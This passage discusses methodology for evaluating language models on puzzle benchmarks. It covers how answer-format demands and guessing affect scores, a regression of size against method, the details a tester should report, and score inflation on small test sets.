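The middle digit stays the same within a row. The first digits in each row are 5, 8 and 1 in some order, and the last digits are 3, 2 and 7. The answer is therefore [8 2 3]. The model had to write the answer in the demanding version. In the easier version, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave a fixed set of answers and counted the model as right if the correct answer had the highest probability.

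Models did better in the easier version, and the gap tended to shrink as models grew. To test this, Hu and Frank fitted a regression of the form

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × size + c × method + d × (size × method)

plus terms for each family of models. The last coefficient, d, shows whether the effect of the method depends on size. It was significant for the digit matrices (p = 0.009), for judging grammar (p = 0.046) and for predicting the next word (p = 0.005), but not for trick questions. The same gap appeared during the training of a single model, which showed the ability earlier in the easier version.

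Guessing may explain part of the result for the matrices. A model that can't solve any of the puzzles would still score 12.5% by guessing among eight options, but almost nothing if it had to write its own answers. A model that can solve 60% and guesses the rest would score 65% with options and 60% without. In this example, the gap shrinks with ability even though the demands of the task have no effect. Next-word prediction doesn't involve guessing from a list, so this objection doesn't undermine the general finding.

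Other evidence on size is mixed. Lee et al. and Fan both found that weaker models usually lose more from a required format, which agrees with Hu and Frank. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared ten models of 1 to 7.6 billion parameters and found no reliable link between size and the gap between a model's best and worst prompts. With only ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link. The one model distilled from a reasoning model had the widest gap on all five benchmarks, from 26 to 92 points.

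Hu and Frank tested only base models and left out chain-of-thought prompting, but their regression suits the 12-prompt test. A tester can run the test on a small and a large model of the same family, replace "method" with the answer format and check whether d differs from zero. If JSON lowers the small model's score much more than the large one's, a leaderboard that uses JSON exaggerates the difference between them.

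Some of a puzzle's demands are part of the ability being tested, so there is a limit to how much a test can simplify the task. Offering a choice of four output grids would save a small model from writing 400 cells, but it would also let the model rule out answers without finding the rule. Accepting any notation removes a demand without giving the model clues to the answer.

### What to report

A reader can check the result only if the tester publishes the following:

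- the exact text of every prompt and wording, with the grid encoding
- the reasoning level, the token limit and the dates of the runs
- both parsers, with the strict and tolerant scores
- the number of replies that were missing or cut off, counted as wrong
- for each comparison, the puzzles lost and gained, not only the totals
- the spread of scores over the wordings and runs

The International Network's guidance also calls for a record of each prompt revision, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Karmakar and Chatterjee want reports to state how the scorer decides whether an answer is right, after a fault in their own scorer made good answers look like failures.

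The rating tutorial recommends intervals around estimates based on only a few prompts or models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology goes further in its report AI 800-3 (2026) and recommends considering mixed models, which are regressions that estimate the effects of language models and questions together. It illustrates them with 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. For the 12-prompt test, such a regression would include a term for each puzzle, so that hard puzzles don't distort the comparison, and one for each part of the prompt. The estimated effect of JSON notation would be the JSON term minus the plain-headings term.

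The headline result should include the number of puzzles. In the ARC survey, the reported scores of systems tested on fewer than 100 puzzles average 65.6%, compared with 38.8% for the others. The survey calls this difference inflation and attributes it to chance, the choice of puzzles and overfitting. Chance would raise the average only if developers published their lucky scores and left out the rest, because small tests produce unlucky scores as often as lucky ones.
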